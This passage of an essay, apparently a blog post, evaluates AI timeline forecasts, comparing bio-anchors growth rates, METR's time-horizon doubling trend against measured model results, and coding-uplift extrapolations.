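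Both sides treat the 2050 median as a failure, and *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* says that a forecast should be judged by whether it was correct. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody knows yet whether the 2050 median is correct. Alexander's evidence that 2050 is too late is that most people now expect an earlier date, and he supports the corrected date of 2030 by saying that it "matches the current vibes". This tests one set of forecasts against another. Measurements have shown, however, that the growth rates were wrong.

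Cotra's model gave about a 9% chance that somebody could afford to train transformative AI by 2031, so even if it arrives that year, the model's forecast will not have been extremely wrong.

### METR's trend as a forecast

Extending METR's time-horizon trend is much simpler and uses only one growth rate. In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It added that the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months in 2024, but the evidence for this came from only six models.

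Models released later let us compare the two rates. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which has a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's revised tasks. All figures are in minutes.

| Model, release in 2025 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April | 71 | 80 | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4, May | 80 | 98 | 101 (58–170) |
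| GPT-5, August | 103 | 152 | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November | 146 | 283 | 320 (170–729) |

All four models did better than either rate predicted, but the four-month rate was much closer. The seven-month rate's predictions fall below METR's interval for three of the four models.

Two things weaken this evidence. On METR's original tasks, the same four models also beat the seven-month rate, but the intervals are wider and include every prediction. METR also gives all the models the same tasks, so a task set that happens to suit recent models would raise all four results.

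The exponential shape has held up better than any particular rate. The doubling time is still 196 days when fitted to the whole period since 2019, but 89 days when fitted only to models since 2024. Forecasters who extrapolate the trend have to choose how much of the past to include, and using only the recent models more than doubles the projected rate of growth.

In early 2026 some forecasters expected the fast period to end soon. They thought it came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and that companies couldn't keep multiplying the computing power they used for it. Faisal reported that by the autumn GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the horizon had doubled almost three times in the less than a year since Claude Opus 4.5, and progress had not slowed. At the seven-month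 doubling rate, the horizon would not have reached 40 hours until spring 2028. METR considers measurements this long unreliable, but the error would have to be very large for the slower forecast to be right.

*AI 2027* forecast even faster progress. A central path from its model has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026. An AI system with a 50% horizon of one week falls well short of that.

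### The part nobody can check yet

Each of these methods needs a threshold at which AI counts as transformative or can replace a company's programmers. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra's range for the computing power required covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. At the growth she assumed, each order of magnitude takes 1.8 years, so the range covers 36 years. At the measured rate, each takes just under a year, so correcting the growth rates still leaves about 19 years of uncertainty.

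An early-2025 update of Davidson's model shows how much a new threshold can shift a forecast. Faster growth rates moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The date moved to around 2030 only when the update also cut the computing power required by a factor of about ten thousand, based on a guess that the AI of late 2024 could automate 1–10% of the tasks in AI research.

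A threshold is too low if AI passes it without becoming transformative. AI can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds, for example, so Alexander rules out the idea that this is enough for AGI. No one can show that a threshold is too high until transformative AI arrives below it. Until then, as with the censored forecasts described earlier, the evidence can only rule out early possibilities.

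With some measures, the forecast date depends less on the choice of threshold. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues began to rely mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They extrapolate the uplift minus one, so that no speed-up counts as zero. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that AI able to replace the programmers would correspond to an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The team's full model puts the threshold at 32, which would add only about four months.

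Nobody knows the current uplift. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 on average. The same calculation gives 33 months if the starting uplift is 1.2 and 13 months if it is 4.
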